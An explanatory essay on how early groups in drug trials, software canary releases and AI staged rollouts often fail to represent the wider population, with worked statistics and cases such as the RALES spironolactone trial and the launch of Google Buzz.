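# Unrepresentative early groups in pilots, trials and staged releases

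## What an early group is for in a staged release

Makers of drugs, software and AI systems usually give a new product to a few people first, then to successively larger groups, checking before each expansion that the results are good enough. This practice is called staged exposure. The people exposed first are the early group. They stand in for the target population, meaning everyone who will be exposed if the product is widely released, and the makers use their results to decide what the rest will get.

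The early group does this job best when it is representative, meaning it matches the target population in the traits that affect the outcome being measured. Other traits don't need to match, so a group made up entirely of left-handed people could be representative for a test of a blood-pressure drug. But if the kidneys clear the drug, a group with no kidney disease could be badly unrepresentative, even if it matched the census in age, sex and income. External validity is the extent to which a result holds for people and settings outside the study, and it can be very low even when the result is correct for the participants.

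### Trial phases and software stages

Medicine has the most formal version of staged exposure. The US regulation *Phases of an investigation* (eCFR) divides the testing of a new drug in humans into three phases. In phase 1, usually with 20 to 80 patients or healthy volunteers, researchers give the drug to humans for the first time and study how the body processes it and which side effects appear as the dose rises. In phase 2, they test whether the drug works in people who have the disease, usually no more than several hundred, and look for common short-term side effects. Phase 3 includes several hundred to several thousand people, enough to weigh the drug's benefits against its risks and to write its label.

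The Food and Drug Administration, the US drug regulator, adds a phase 4 of monitoring after approval. Its public guide, *Step 3*, estimates that about 70% of drugs go on from phase 1, 33% from phase 2 and 25 to 30% from phase 3, so six or seven in every hundred pass all three. Most of the safety data come from phase 3, because the smaller studies before it can miss less common side effects.

Software companies go through a comparable series in days or hours. The usual order is staff first (called dogfooding), then outsiders who have opted in to unfinished versions, then a small share of ordinary users, then everyone. Facebook's *Rapid release at massive scale* (2017) describes one such system. New code for the website went to employees first, and an emergency stop button could keep it from going further. If there were no alarms, the code went to 2% of the live site, where engineers looked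 for unusual cases that automated tests and employees had missed. It then went to the whole site. Facebook's phone apps had about a million volunteer testers on Android alone.

The 2% step is a canary release. *Canarying Releases*, a Google chapter for engineers who run large services, defines this as giving a change to part of a service for a limited time and comparing that part with the rest before deciding whether to proceed. A small canary reduces the harm from a faulty version. If the version fails on 20% of requests and receives only 5% of traffic, the overall error rate is 1%. Engineers have to measure the canary separately because a 1% rise across the whole service may look like ordinary noise. Google adds that the calculation covers only failed requests. A data leak is different because switching off the new version doesn't undo it.

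AI developers have adopted much of this approach. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods for AI agents (systems that act through software tools), includes a release plan with a canary stage that rolls back automatically on signs such as leakage alerts or abnormal tool use. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as summarized by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, gives phased access as an example of a safety measure, with registered users admitted first and access widened after successful monitoring.

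### One rollout, from 1% to 100%

*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a system for releasing new features at Uber. In its example, the target population is everyone in the US who uses a certain version of the Android app, and the release takes five days.

| Day | Get the new feature | Control group | Outside the comparison |
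|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| 2 | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Suppose the app has 100,000 such users. On the first day, 1,000 of them, picked at random, get the feature. Another 1,000 keep the old version and serve as the control group. The remaining 98,000 also keep the old version, but the analysts don't use their data. The system compares how many sessions in each group include a successful login, how many end in an order and how many crash. If the new version does significantly worse, the system alerts the developers, and they or the system can turn the feature off for everyone. If no alert comes, the feature moves to the next stage.

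The stopping rule needs a special kind of statistics. An ordinary test keeps false alarms to 5% only if someone looks at the results once, at a time fixed in advance. A system that looks every hour for a week has 168 chances to mistake a fluke for a fault. A sequential test allows for this with a wider margin of error, one that holds however often anyone looks. In Uber's version the margin on the difference between the groups is

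√{ [V(V + τ)/τ] × [2 ln(1/α) + ln((V + τ)/V)] }

where V is the variance of the measured difference (it shrinks as the groups grow), α is the tolerated rate of false alarms, and τ sets the size of effect to which the test is most sensitive.

If each user has one session a day and 70% of sessions normally end in an order, a fault that cuts this share to 66.5% causes a drop of 3.5 percentage points. With 1,000 users in each group on the first day, and τ tuned to a drop of that size, the margin is about 6.4 points, compared with 4.0 for a single planned look, so the drop will most likely go unnoticed that day. With 5,000 in each group on the second day, the margin falls to 2.8 points and the fault will probably show. By then it will have led to around 35 lost orders on the first day and up to 175 on the second, compared with 3,500 a day if the release had gone to everyone immediately.

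Zhao and colleagues tested their system on a week of real app data, to which they added artificial faults that worsened a key measure by 5% on average. The fixed schedule caught 97% of the faults, after 58 hours on average, and raised a false alarm in 1% of runs without a fault. These are good results, but they apply only to faults that show up within days in something the company already measures.

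### Protection against information

An early group limits the damage if the product is bad and provides information about whether it is bad. These purposes conflict, first over the size of the group, because a smaller group limits the damage more but gives less precise information. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, describe this problem at LinkedIn, which was running more than 5,000 experiments a year. If a share q of users gets the new version and the rest keep the old one, the variance of the comparison is proportional to 1/q(1 − q). This is 4 at an even split and about 101 when q is 1%, so the margin of error at 1% is about five times as wide. Xu and colleagues conclude that the small first stages are for containing risk and that nobody should base the final decision on them. They advise moving to 50% as soon as the risk looks small and staying there for at least a week.

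Releasing a feature too cautiously can do more damage than releasing it faster. In one example, a new feature lowers revenue by 1%, which is too little to detect with 10% of users even after two weeks. Giving it to 50% of users for two days would reveal the drop and lose less revenue, because half the users for two days is less total exposure than a tenth of them for fourteen.

The conflict over who takes part is harder to avoid. ICH, the international body that harmonises drug-testing standards, allows researchers in its current guideline on clinical studies to define a study population narrowly, to reduce the risk to participants, or broadly, to resemble the people who would use the drug. It puts the protection of participants first in early studies and expects later studies to include a more varied population. The older version, *General Considerations for Clinical Trials* (1997), followed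 the same order, with strict selection at first and then broader groups that reflect the target population.

Suppose a side effect injures one in 1,000 robust people and one in 20 frail people, and a tenth of the target population is frail. A trial of 1,000 robust volunteers would be expected to injure one person, which researchers could easily put down to chance. A trial of 1,000 representative people would be expected to injure about six, five of them frail. Testing on the robust group therefore spares about five people an injury. But if researchers then release the product to a million people in the target population because the trial injured only one person, about 5,900 will be injured.

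When nobody knows how harmful a first dose will be, there is a strong case for starting with the people best able to survive a bad reaction. But a narrow group becomes a problem if it never broadens, and even in the large trials before a drug's approval, participants tend to be healthier than later patients.

### What the canary was for

Miners carried canaries for nearly the opposite reason. According to Smithsonian magazine's *What Happened to the Canary in the Coal Mine?*, the physiologist John Scott Haldane investigated an explosion at a Welsh colliery in 1896, blamed carbon monoxide, and proposed taking animals underground that were more sensitive to the gas than people. The US Bureau of Mines circular *Gases Found in Coal Mines* (1916) recommends canaries over mice, sparrows and pigeons because of their sensitivity to the gas. The Colliery Guardian (1913) reported that pigeons were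 "not sensitive enough", showing only slight distress after 11 minutes in air with 0.25% carbon monoxide. The same article describes a man who left the gas after 20 minutes feeling little discomfort and was very sick an hour later.

Canaries were imperfect detectors of carbon monoxide. *Tests of Carbon Monoxide Detector In Mines* (Harrington and Dyer, 1921) put the level at which they quickly show distress at 0.15%, but said that anything above 0.1% quickly and seriously affects men doing hard work. A canary at rest may therefore have been a poor guide to the danger for a working miner. Still, it was sound to reason that if the most sensitive creature present is well, the others probably are too.

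A software canary is an ordinary slice of users, no more sensitive than the rest, and is useful because it is small. Staff, opt-in testers and healthy volunteers are often less sensitive than the people who come later. Harm in these groups is therefore fairly good evidence of harm to later ones, since a drug that injures healthy adults, for example, will usually injure sick ones too. A lack of harm is much weaker evidence that later groups will be safe.

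### When nobody can check the output

People judge most products using knowledge of how they work as well as outcomes. An engineer can read the code, and a pharmacologist who knows that the kidneys clear a drug can warn about patients with kidney disease before any of them takes it. Such knowledge makes up for some of what an early group leaves out.

Suppose an AI system proposes a treatment, or a plan for running a hospital, that goes beyond what any expert understands. Doctors can still try the treatment and count how many patients recover. Those results may be the main evidence, and doctors can observe them only in people who were exposed. Nobody has a theory from which to derive the warning about kidney patients, so the make-up of the early group matters more than it does for an ordinary drug.

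Experts can still check the parts of a plan they understand. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends assessing language-model features without risk to patients before any limited rollout, and fixing the rollout's stopping criteria in advance. But nobody can check accuracy in the hard cases, because nobody can recognise the right answer.

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says developers must test AI systems in the real world because it does not assume that theory can predict every problem. The company later found failures that its pre-release tests had missed during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It paused access, built new tests and added monitoring, then restored limited access. The early group served its purpose, at least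 for failures that could arise in the company's own use.

Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, argued that the earlier statement tilts the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). The make-up of the early group can strengthen this objection. People who are hard to harm tend to produce little evidence of danger, so if a lack of evidence counts as permission, the release will tend to go ahead.

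### Too small, or the wrong kind

An early group can fail to reveal a harm because it is too small or because it has the wrong people in it. Zhao and colleagues describe both faults. They write that the absence of an alert does not prove that a feature is sound, since the sample may be too small to show the problem. They also describe how a company may run an experiment in a couple of cities and then release the feature in every city, to people the experiment never covered.

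Adding participants fixes only the first fault. In the invented case above, 100,000 robust volunteers would suffer about 100 injuries, which would give researchers a very precise estimate of the volunteers' rate, one in 1,000. The rate in the target population would still be almost six times as high. The timing of a test can mislead in a similar way. Google notes that many performance problems appear only under heavy load, so a canary release at a quiet time of day is unlikely to trigger them.

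A random sample avoids an unrepresentative mix of users, but it can still include very few of the people most at risk. If one user in 1,000 is especially vulnerable, a random group of 1,000 will contain one such person on average, and more than a third of such groups will contain none. The way a company scores risk can also obscure harm to those few. At LinkedIn, Xu and colleagues multiplied the size of an effect by the share of users it touched and by the share of traffic exposed, so harm confined to a few people scored low. They set a minimum for both shares because they considered a severe effect too risky even when it reached only a small set of users.

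## How clinical trials end up with healthier participants

People who join medical studies tend to be healthier than people who don't, which is called the healthy-volunteer effect. In drug trials, several other kinds of selection add to it. For their results to count, patients have to meet the written entry rules, get an invitation from a recruiter, agree to take part and stay to the end. Each step tends to exclude people who are older, sicker or on more medicines. The first people to take a new drug usually don't have the disease it is meant to treat.

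### The first people to take a drug

*Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* (Karakunnel, Bui and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual phase 1 trial, in which groups of three to six healthy volunteers take rising doses. Researchers use healthy people because they have no illness to distort measurements of how the body handles the drug. They are also quicker to recruit, and using them avoids giving patients doses too low to help. The main exception is cancer drugs that damage DNA, which researchers have traditionally given only to cancer patients.

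Clinics screen volunteers to check that they are healthy. Krohmer, König and colleagues (2026), in *How to Optimize Healthy Volunteer Screening and Enrolment in Clinical Trials*, reviewed the records of 900 people screened at Heidelberg University Hospital over ten years for 30 phase 1 trials. Their median age was 26, and at least 38% were students. Even so, 287 (31.9%) failed the screening. Abnormal blood or urine tests made up 35% of the recorded reasons, and medical history, most often allergies or psychiatric conditions, made up another 15%. Krohmer and colleagues cite higher failure rates elsewhere, from 42% in France to 72% in China.

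Healthy volunteers aren't necessarily well off. Of the 178 American volunteers interviewed for *Healthy volunteers' perceptions of risk in US Phase I clinical trials*, 74% were men, 68% came from racial or ethnic minorities, and more than half had been in at least five phase 1 trials. Repeat participation probably adds some selection, since people who react badly to a trial drug have less reason to join another trial.

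Few of these volunteers come to serious harm. Karakunnel and colleagues cite an analysis of Pfizer's phase 1 sites in which 11,028 volunteers had 34 serious adverse events, none of them life-threatening. (A serious adverse event is one that causes death, threatens life, requires hospital care or does lasting damage, whether or not the drug caused it.) But in London in 2006, all six people who received the antibody TGN1412 needed intensive care. In Rennes in 2016, a volunteer died after repeated doses of the drug BIA 10-2474, although single doses twice as large had raised no concern.

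### Rules on paper

Later trials recruit patients, but their entry rules exclude many people with the disease. *Exclusion rates in randomized controlled trials of treatments for physical conditions* (He, Morales and Guthrie, 2020) reviewed 50 studies that had applied trials' entry rules to real groups of patients. Across 305 trials, the median trial would have excluded 77.1% of the people with the disease it was meant to treat. Only 16 would have excluded fewer than a quarter.

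| Condition | Trials | Median share of patients excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 17 | 96.0% |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) | 51 | 84.3% |
| High blood pressure | 22 | 83.0% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 7 | 81.7% |
| Heart failure | 25 | 65.0% |
| Atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) | 4 | 34.9% |

These percentages are rough. Most of the 50 studies applied only some of each trial's rules, so their exclusion rates are too low. Others compared a trial with patients for whom the treatment wasn't really intended, so their rates are probably too high. The average exclusion rate was 59.9% in the comparisons that He and colleagues considered sound, and they found no significant improvement between the trials of the 1990s and those of the 2010s.

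The rules that excluded patients mostly concerned other illnesses, other medicines and age. But of the studies that listed their rules, four in five also had one about the severity of the disease, which usually selected patients whose disease was worse or less well controlled. Trial participants can therefore have a more severe form of the disease being studied than the average patient, while being healthier in other respects.

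People with several illnesses are among the most commonly excluded. According to *Clinical drug trials in general practice*, more than three-quarters of the trials for chronic conditions registered in 2014 and 2015 excluded them. The effect can be extreme in diseases of old age, because few older people have only one illness. *Multimorbidity in dementia* describes a simulation that applied the entry rules for trials of two Alzheimer's drugs, aducanumab and lecanemab, to 237 people with early disease from a general population. Only 5% would have qualified for the aducanumab trials and 8% for the lecanemab trial. Among patients at a specialist clinic, 27% met the aducanumab rules, so the share who qualify depends a good deal on where the patients come from.

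Very few drug trials include pregnant women. Brown University's *Fewer than 1% of U.S. clinical drug trials enroll pregnant participants* (2025) reports that 0.8% of 90,860 drug trials involving women aged 18 to 45 included anyone pregnant. The figure for trials submitted to the British regulator between 2019 and 2023 was 1.1%, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Experts back call to include pregnant women in clinical trials*. Victoria Male, an immunologist at Imperial College London, told the journal that insurance costs can deter sponsors from including them. The older reason is thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects.

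Most of these rules are defensible individually. In *Eligibility Criteria of Randomized Clinical Trials in Critical Care Medicine*, Heirali, Heybati and colleagues (2025) examined 75 intensive-care trials from five leading journals and judged about 95% of the exclusions to be at least potentially justifiable. Excluding pregnant patients was more contentious, and of the 57 trials that did so, they found the justification strong in 19, possible in 19 and poor in 19.

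The median trial in the sample had 19 exclusion rules, and even small exclusions add up. If each rule removed 5% of patients, and the rules worked independently, only 38% of patients would be left. In practice, several rules often exclude the same frail person, so the total loss would be smaller but more concentrated among frail people.

### From eligible to enrolled

Some eligibility rules leave a lot to the judgment of the person applying them. Nearly half of the trials in *Analysis of eligibility criteria in Alzheimer's and related dementias clinical trials* had at least three exclusions with no clear definition, such as an unspecified medical condition. In *Exclusion of older adults from clinical trials in cancer-related pain*, 16% of trials had broad exclusions open to interpretation.

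Recruiters also pass over people who meet every entry rule. *Understanding the perspectives of recruiters is key to improving randomised controlled trial enrolment* brings together interviews in which staff describe some patients as eligible but not suitable. Sometimes a patient's own doctor stops recruiters from approaching the patient, and the reason can be as minor as a recent house move. The motive is often kindness, but it can also be practical, because a patient who seems likely to leave early or fall ill makes more work and weakens the results. These decisions may not appear in the trial's published entry rules.

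The patient then has to agree, which removes people who are unwilling or unable to consent. Of the 68 British cancer trials in *Reviewing inclusivity of the UK bladder and head and neck oncology trial portfolio*, nine excluded anyone without the mental capacity to consent, and none of the nine let another person consent for them. Only three others said that a legal representative could. In Heirali and colleagues' sample, 14 of the 75 trials excluded people over communication problems, mostly because they didn't speak the required language.

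Finally, some participants leave before the trial ends. *Exclusion criteria in clinical trials of treatments for neuropathic pain* found that, on average, 61% of the people screened for nerve pain trials enrolled and 53% completed them, so about one in eight of those who enrolled dropped out. That loss is small compared with the earlier ones, but it may do more damage to the evidence on safety. If people leave because the drug makes them ill, and researchers count only those who finish, the results omit those illnesses.

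The effects of these steps multiply. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 people have a disease and 300 of them are frail. The trial's written rules admit 10% of the frail patients and 35% of the robust ones. Recruiters approach 50% of the frail patients who qualify and 90% of the robust ones. Of those approached, 40% of the frail and 60% of the robust agree to join. Of those who join, 70% of the frail and 90% of the robust stay to the end.

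| After this step | Frail | Robust | Frail share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with the disease | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Written rules | 30 | 245 | 11% |
| Recruiters' choice | 15 | 221 | 6% |
| Consent | 6 | 132 | 4% |
| Completion | 4 | 119 | 3% |

The written rules cause most of the drop in the frail share here. But if they were removed and the other steps stayed the same, frail people would still make up only about 11% of participants at the end.

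### Volunteering on its own

Trial entry rules already select for healthier people, which makes the separate effect of volunteering hard to see. That effect is easier to see in UK Biobank, a long-term observational study of half a million people that didn't screen anyone for good health. Its organisers invited 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69 who were registered with the National Health Service and lived within about 25 miles of an assessment centre. Only 5.5% of those invited took part.

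Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants*, compared participants with people who did not join and with national survey data. In the least deprived areas, 8.3% of people joined, compared with 3.1% in the most deprived. Among men aged 45 to 54, 15% of participants smoked, compared with 22% nationally, and 4.6% reported cardiovascular disease, compared with 10.9% nationally. Among women of the same age, 2.4% of participants reported cardiovascular disease, compared with 10.3% nationally.

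Participants also died at much lower rates than the general population. At ages 70 to 74, the rate was 46.2% lower for men and 55.5% lower for women.

Simple demographic checks would not have revealed this. The participants were 94.6% white, almost exactly the share in the 2001 census for their age group (by 2011 it had fallen to 91.3%). The study also had plenty of older people, since 9% of those invited at 60 or over took part, compared with 3% of those aged 40 to 44, but they were unusually healthy for their age. Fry and colleagues think the links between habits and diseases may still apply to the wider population, but the participants' death rates do not apply to it.

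A group can be healthier overall without having lower rates of every disease. Li, Dite and colleagues (2025), in *Cancer incidence inconsistency between UK Biobank participants and the population*, followed 466,163 participants who had no cancer when they joined, for a median of 12 years. They calculated each person's chance of a cancer diagnosis from national rates for people of the same sex, age and year of birth. These chances added up to 52,840 expected cases, but there were 47,535, or 10% fewer.

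Most individual cancers were rarer than expected, with cervical, lung, head and neck, and oesophageal cancers all more than 30% below the national rate. Prostate cancer and melanoma were about 20% above it. Li and colleagues suggest that health-conscious men are more likely to have the blood test that detects prostate cancer, and that better-off people may spend more time in the sun or have their moles checked more often. If they are right about the tests, some of the extra cases are cancers that would have gone unnoticed in other people. An early group that watches its health closely could similarly report a minor side effect more often than later users, while having fewer serious ones.

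The healthy-volunteer effect isn't universal. According to *Comparison of Demographic and Clinical Characteristics of Taiwan Biobank Participants With Nonparticipants*, the biobank's volunteers had less cancer than matched non-participants but a higher death rate. Most other illnesses were about as common in both groups. It is safer to measure how volunteers differ in each case than to assume they are healthier.

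### Using serious adverse events as a yardstick

Trials rarely publish how frail their participants were or how many other illnesses they had, but they must report serious adverse events. These include deaths and hospital admissions from any cause, such as a fall or pneumonia. If the participants resembled ordinary patients, they should be hospitalised or die about as often as ordinary patients do.

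Hanlon, Butterly and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing trial representativeness using serious adverse events*, turned this idea into a measurement. They took health records covering 2.3 million people in Wales and, for each of 21 conditions, calculated how often patients of each age and sex died or had an urgent hospital admission. Then they applied those rates to the people in each trial:

expected events = sum over age and sex groups of (participants × years of follow-up × routine-care rate)

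The expected number of events is the number that would have occurred if the participants had been typical patients of the same age and sex. If the observed number divided by the expected number is below 1, the participants did better than typical patients.

Suppose a trial follows 600 younger and 400 older people for half a year. Typical patients have 0.2 events a year in the younger group and 0.4 in the older group. At those rates, the younger participants would have 60 events (600 × 0.5 × 0.2) and the older participants 80 (400 × 0.5 × 0.4), for an expected total of 140. If the trial records 84 events, the ratio of recorded to expected events is 0.60.

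That happens to be the median of the real results. Across 483 trials with 636,267 participants, the ratio was below 1 for 18 of the 21 conditions, and for 12 of them chance was an unlikely explanation. These are some of the pooled figures:

| Condition | Trials | Observed/expected ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia | 3 | 0.27 | 0.17–0.44 |
| Parkinson's disease | 14 | 0.44 | 0.34–0.55 |
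| Type 2 diabetes | 173 | 0.46 | 0.43–0.50 |
| COPD | 94 | 0.60 | 0.55–0.64 |
| Inflammatory bowel disease | 7 | 0.87 | 0.58–1.29 |
| Pulmonary hypertension | 2 | 1.12 | 0.39–3.67 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 9 | 1.13 | 0.39–3.07 |
| Thromboembolism (blood clots) | 4 | 1.85 | 0.51–5.80 |

The three conditions with ratios above 1 have such wide intervals that their true ratios could easily be below 1, like the rest. At the other end, participants in dementia trials had about a quarter of the expected events, even after allowing for age. Their average age was about 74, compared with 82 among Welsh patients with dementia, so the full difference between participants and patients was bigger than the ratio implies.

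Hanlon and colleagues also had individual records from 125 trials, which let them adjust for the number of other illnesses each person had. Most of the ratios moved closer to 1 but stayed below it, so something else about the participants was protecting them. A count of illnesses doesn't measure how severe each illness is or how frail or poor the person is, and recruiters and patients may respond to all of these.

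Deliberately recruiting older people does not necessarily make a trial's participants representative. *Observed and expected serious adverse event rates in randomised clinical trials* (Hanlon, Corcoran and colleagues, 2021) examined 110 trials of blood-pressure drugs, 11 of which took only people aged 60 or over. Those 11 had 1.76 times as many serious adverse events as the others, so they did reach people at greater risk. But their participants were evidently still fit for their age, because patients of the same age and sex who started similar drugs in ordinary care had nearly five times as many events. In the same comparison for the standard trials, patients in ordinary care had about four times as many.

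Factors other than selection could also lower the ratio. Participants may get better care than other patients, which would keep some of them out of hospital, and sponsors may fail to report some events. The Welsh comparison group included people who would never have been given the trial drug because it was unsafe for them or their disease was at the wrong stage. Most of the trials were also international, though the ratio looked similar whether or not a trial had a British site.

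If a drug itself put people in hospital, it would raise the ratio and hide some of the difference. Hanlon and colleagues checked for this by comparing event rates in the treated and untreated groups, and found them generally similar. They warn that this might not hold for treatments as toxic as chemotherapy. The best sign that the ratio reflects selection is that, in diabetes, many of the ratios closest to 1 came from trials that had sought out patients with kidney disease or a high risk of heart disease.

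The ratio of 0.46 for diabetes means that trial participants were about half as likely as ordinary patients to become seriously ill from any cause. It doesn't follow that a diabetes drug will cause about twice as many side effects in ordinary use, because how much more harm a drug does in frailer people depends on how it causes harm. That has to be examined for particular drugs.

### Spironolactone after the RALES trial

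Spironolactone is an old, cheap drug that helps the body shed salt and water by blocking the hormone aldosterone. Aldosterone also makes the kidneys get rid of potassium, so patients on spironolactone tend to retain it. So do patients on ACE inhibitors, a standard treatment for heart failure. Too much potassium in the blood, called hyperkalaemia, can stop the heart. The kidneys usually keep the level under control, but they may not if they are failing.

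The Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study (RALES) tested spironolactone (brand name Aldactone) against a placebo in patients with severe heart failure. Pfizer's *14.1 Heart Failure*, a section of the drug's label, lists the entry rules. Patients needed a heart that pumped out no more than 35% of the blood in its main chamber with each beat, and symptoms at rest or on slight effort. The researchers excluded anyone with potassium above 5.0 mEq/L, more than 2.5 mg/dL of creatinine (a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail), or a recent 25% rise in creatinine. Participants therefore had reasonably healthy kidneys despite their severe heart failure.

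The RALES participants also had blood tests every four weeks for the first 12 weeks, then every three months for the rest of the first year, then every six months. They were fairly young for people with heart failure. Two Belgian geriatricians, quoted in *Some question study results on spironolactone treatment for CHF*, noted that the average age in RALES was 65, while the average in their own practice was 83. They added that older people can have poor kidney function even when their creatinine looks normal, so the creatinine limit might not protect them.

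RALES found that spironolactone significantly improved patients' outcomes, and doctors quickly began to prescribe the drug after the trial was published in 1999. In *Rates of hyperkalemia after publication of the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study*, Juurlink, Mamdani and colleagues (2004) linked prescription claims to hospital records for more than 1.3 million people in Ontario aged 66 or over, from 1994 to 2001, and looked for a change in trend when RALES was published. Their main figures are for patients on ACE inhibitors who had recently been in hospital with heart failure.

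| Per 1,000 patients | 1994 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Spironolactone prescriptions | 34 | 149 |
| Hospital admissions for hyperkalaemia | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| Deaths associated with hyperkalaemia | 0.3 | 2.0 |

Prescriptions rose a little more than fourfold, and so did admissions. Juurlink and colleagues compared the numbers for 2001 with those expected from earlier years. They estimated 560 extra admissions for hyperkalaemia in the province that year (95% interval 285 to 754) and 73 extra deaths in hospital (95% interval 27 to 120).

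Deaths from all causes and readmissions for heart failure did not fall significantly. This doesn't rule out a benefit, because only about 12 in every 100 of these patients were newly on spironolactone, so a real benefit could have been too small to show up in the totals. A study of trends also can't prove that the drug caused the extra admissions, but the sudden change after RALES and the drug's known effect on potassium make it the likely cause.

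Ordinary patients may have done so much worse than those in the trial because doctors gave the drug to frailer people than RALES had tested it on, or because they gave it to similar people but checked their blood less often. Juurlink and colleagues seem to have suspected both, since they recommended more judicious prescribing and closer laboratory monitoring.

Good evidence suggests that the patients were frailer. In a study of American veterans in Maryland, described by HCPLive (2006), patients on spironolactone had far more hyperkalaemia than those in RALES. The veterans were older and had worse kidney function, and some had creatinine or potassium levels that would have excluded them from the trial. Other medicines mattered too. In a later Ontario study of people aged 66 or over taking spironolactone, reported by Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, a prescription for the antibiotic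 co-trimoxazole raised the risk of hospital admission for hyperkalaemia about twelvefold.

The evidence for monitoring comes from *Spironolactone use and renal toxicity* (Wei, Struthers and colleagues, 2010), which repeated the Ontario analysis in Tayside, a Scottish region of about 400,000 people, and got a very different result. Among patients with recent heart failure who were taking an ACE inhibitor, like those in Ontario's main figures, spironolactone use rose from 19.8 per 100 patients in early 1999 to 70.1 per 100 in late 2001. Over the same period, the rate of high potassium in blood tests (above 6 mmol/l) fell from 9.9 to 6.9 per 100 patients, and by 2007 it was 2.9. Hospital admissions for hyperkalaemia stayed at two or three in each quarter that Wei and colleagues report.

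Even in a region as small as Tayside, an increase on Ontario's scale would have been hard to miss, especially because Tayside's doctors appear to have used the drug more freely than Ontario's. If one in six Tayside residents was over 65, such an increase would have meant roughly 30 extra admissions a year, or about seven a quarter.

Wei and colleagues credit careful monitoring. The number of potassium tests in patients on spironolactone doubled between early 1999 and late 2001, from 5,246 to 10,534 per half-year. The number of patients also doubled, so each had about five tests per half-year both before and after RALES. The trial required four in the first six months, so on average doctors in Tayside tested their patients at least as often as the researchers had tested theirs. Mildly raised potassium became more common, which is consistent with doctors catching the problem early. Of the 578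 patients whose potassium rose above 6 mmol/l between 1995 and 2001, 78% stopped taking the drug.

In *Underestimating Risk*, a reply to *Spironolactone use and renal toxicity* on the BMJ's website, critics objected that the Scottish study included younger patients and didn't adjust for other differences between patients. Both points are fair, and Wei and colleagues acknowledged the second. The critics also noted that the health service paid family doctors to do these tests from 2004. That may help explain the testing in 2007, but it can't explain the increase between 1999 and 2001.

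Their strongest evidence comes from the Scottish data. Among the heart-failure patients who developed hyperkalaemia, 76% had previously had a creatinine level above 220 μmol/l. This is the RALES limit in different units, according to the trial criteria listed in AAFP's *Tips from Other Journals*. Most of these Tayside patients would therefore have been ineligible for the trial at some point because of poor kidney function.

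The two explanations are compatible, and they probably compound each other. Kidney function affects how often potassium rises dangerously, and testing affects how often a rise puts the patient in hospital. Suppose that potassium rises dangerously in 5% of patients with good kidneys and 20% of patients with poor ones, and that careful testing catches 90% of these rises in time while casual testing catches 40%. With good kidneys and careful testing, 0.5% of patients end up in hospital. Poor kidneys alone raise this to 2%, casual testing alone raises it to 3%, and the two together raise it to 12%, or 24 times the original figure. Patients in RALES had both kinds of protection, so doctors couldn't tell from its results how much depended on either.

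## How software and AI tests end up with expert and frequent users

Software companies rarely screen their first users the way a clinic screens volunteers, but their early groups are narrow too. A company usually begins with the people who are easiest to reach: its own staff, organisations it has chosen, volunteers, and whoever is using the product that week. Most of them know the product well or use it often. Children and people in crisis may be missing because the rules of the product or the study formally exclude them.

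### Employees

Testing on staff, or dogfooding, is quick and cheap. Staff can report a fault directly to the engineer responsible, and nobody outside sees the unfinished version. But the group has no children and hardly anyone who is new to the technology, out of work or too ill to work. Staff also know roughly how the product should work and can ask a colleague when it doesn't.

Google Buzz is a well-documented example of what a test group of expert and frequent users can miss. Google added Buzz, a social network, to Gmail in February 2010. To save new users from building a network by hand, Buzz automatically set them up to follow the people they emailed and chatted with most. Their public profiles could then display this list unless they found the checkbox that kept it private.

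According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Google received thousands of complaints from people worried about their email contacts being exposed. The contacts sometimes included ex-spouses, patients, students, employers or competitors. A therapist's most frequent contacts may well be patients, so publishing those contacts could reveal who is in therapy.

Todd Jackson, the product manager for Buzz, apologised four days after its launch. By then, tens of millions of people had started using it. Jackson (2010) announced in *A new Buzz start-up experience based on your feedback* that Google would replace automatic following with suggestions that users had to approve.

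Google had tested Buzz only on its employees. Mike Yang, a Google lawyer, told reporters at a briefing covered by Search Engine Land that they had used it for months without raising privacy concerns. He conceded that the company hadn't fully appreciated how much people's expectations of privacy vary. eWeek's *Google Buzz Privacy Backlash Not Anticipated, Google Says* puts the number of employees at more than 20,000 and adds that Google skipped its Trusted Tester programme, which gives unreleased products to employees' friends and relatives. Google had used the programme for earlier services, according to Gizmodo.

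Twenty thousand people is a large early group. If one Gmail user in 1,000 had a frequent contact they badly needed to keep private, a representative group of that size would have included about 20 such users, and some of them would probably have complained. But Google employees probably email other Google employees most, and they have little reason to hide that they know their colleagues.

Attitudes may also have differed. In TechRadar's *We talk to Todd Jackson, the man in charge of Gmail*, the interviewer asked whether the tech industry fails to understand that other people want to share less. Jackson said this was no excuse, but agreed that people in the industry more commonly believe that everyone benefits when everyone shares. But he also recalled a Google study in which people didn't want to make their own photos public but wanted everyone else to.

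A wider group of testers might not have saved Buzz. Employees' friends and relatives probably resemble employees in many ways, and some of the trouble came from decisions Google could have questioned without any testers. Google's privacy lawyers normally reviewed products from an early stage, but Yang still defended the choice to make users opt out. The FTC also alleged that Google enrolled some people in parts of Buzz after they had declined to join. Google agreed to settle the charges in 2011, without admitting it had broken the law, and accepted independent privacy audits every two years for 20 years.

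### Invited organisations and volunteers

An AI developer can also start with organisations it has chosen, such as business customers or research groups. This makes sense for a model that could be misused to do damage, because the developer knows who has access and can withdraw it. These outside users may also have difficult problems that the developer's own staff would not think to try.

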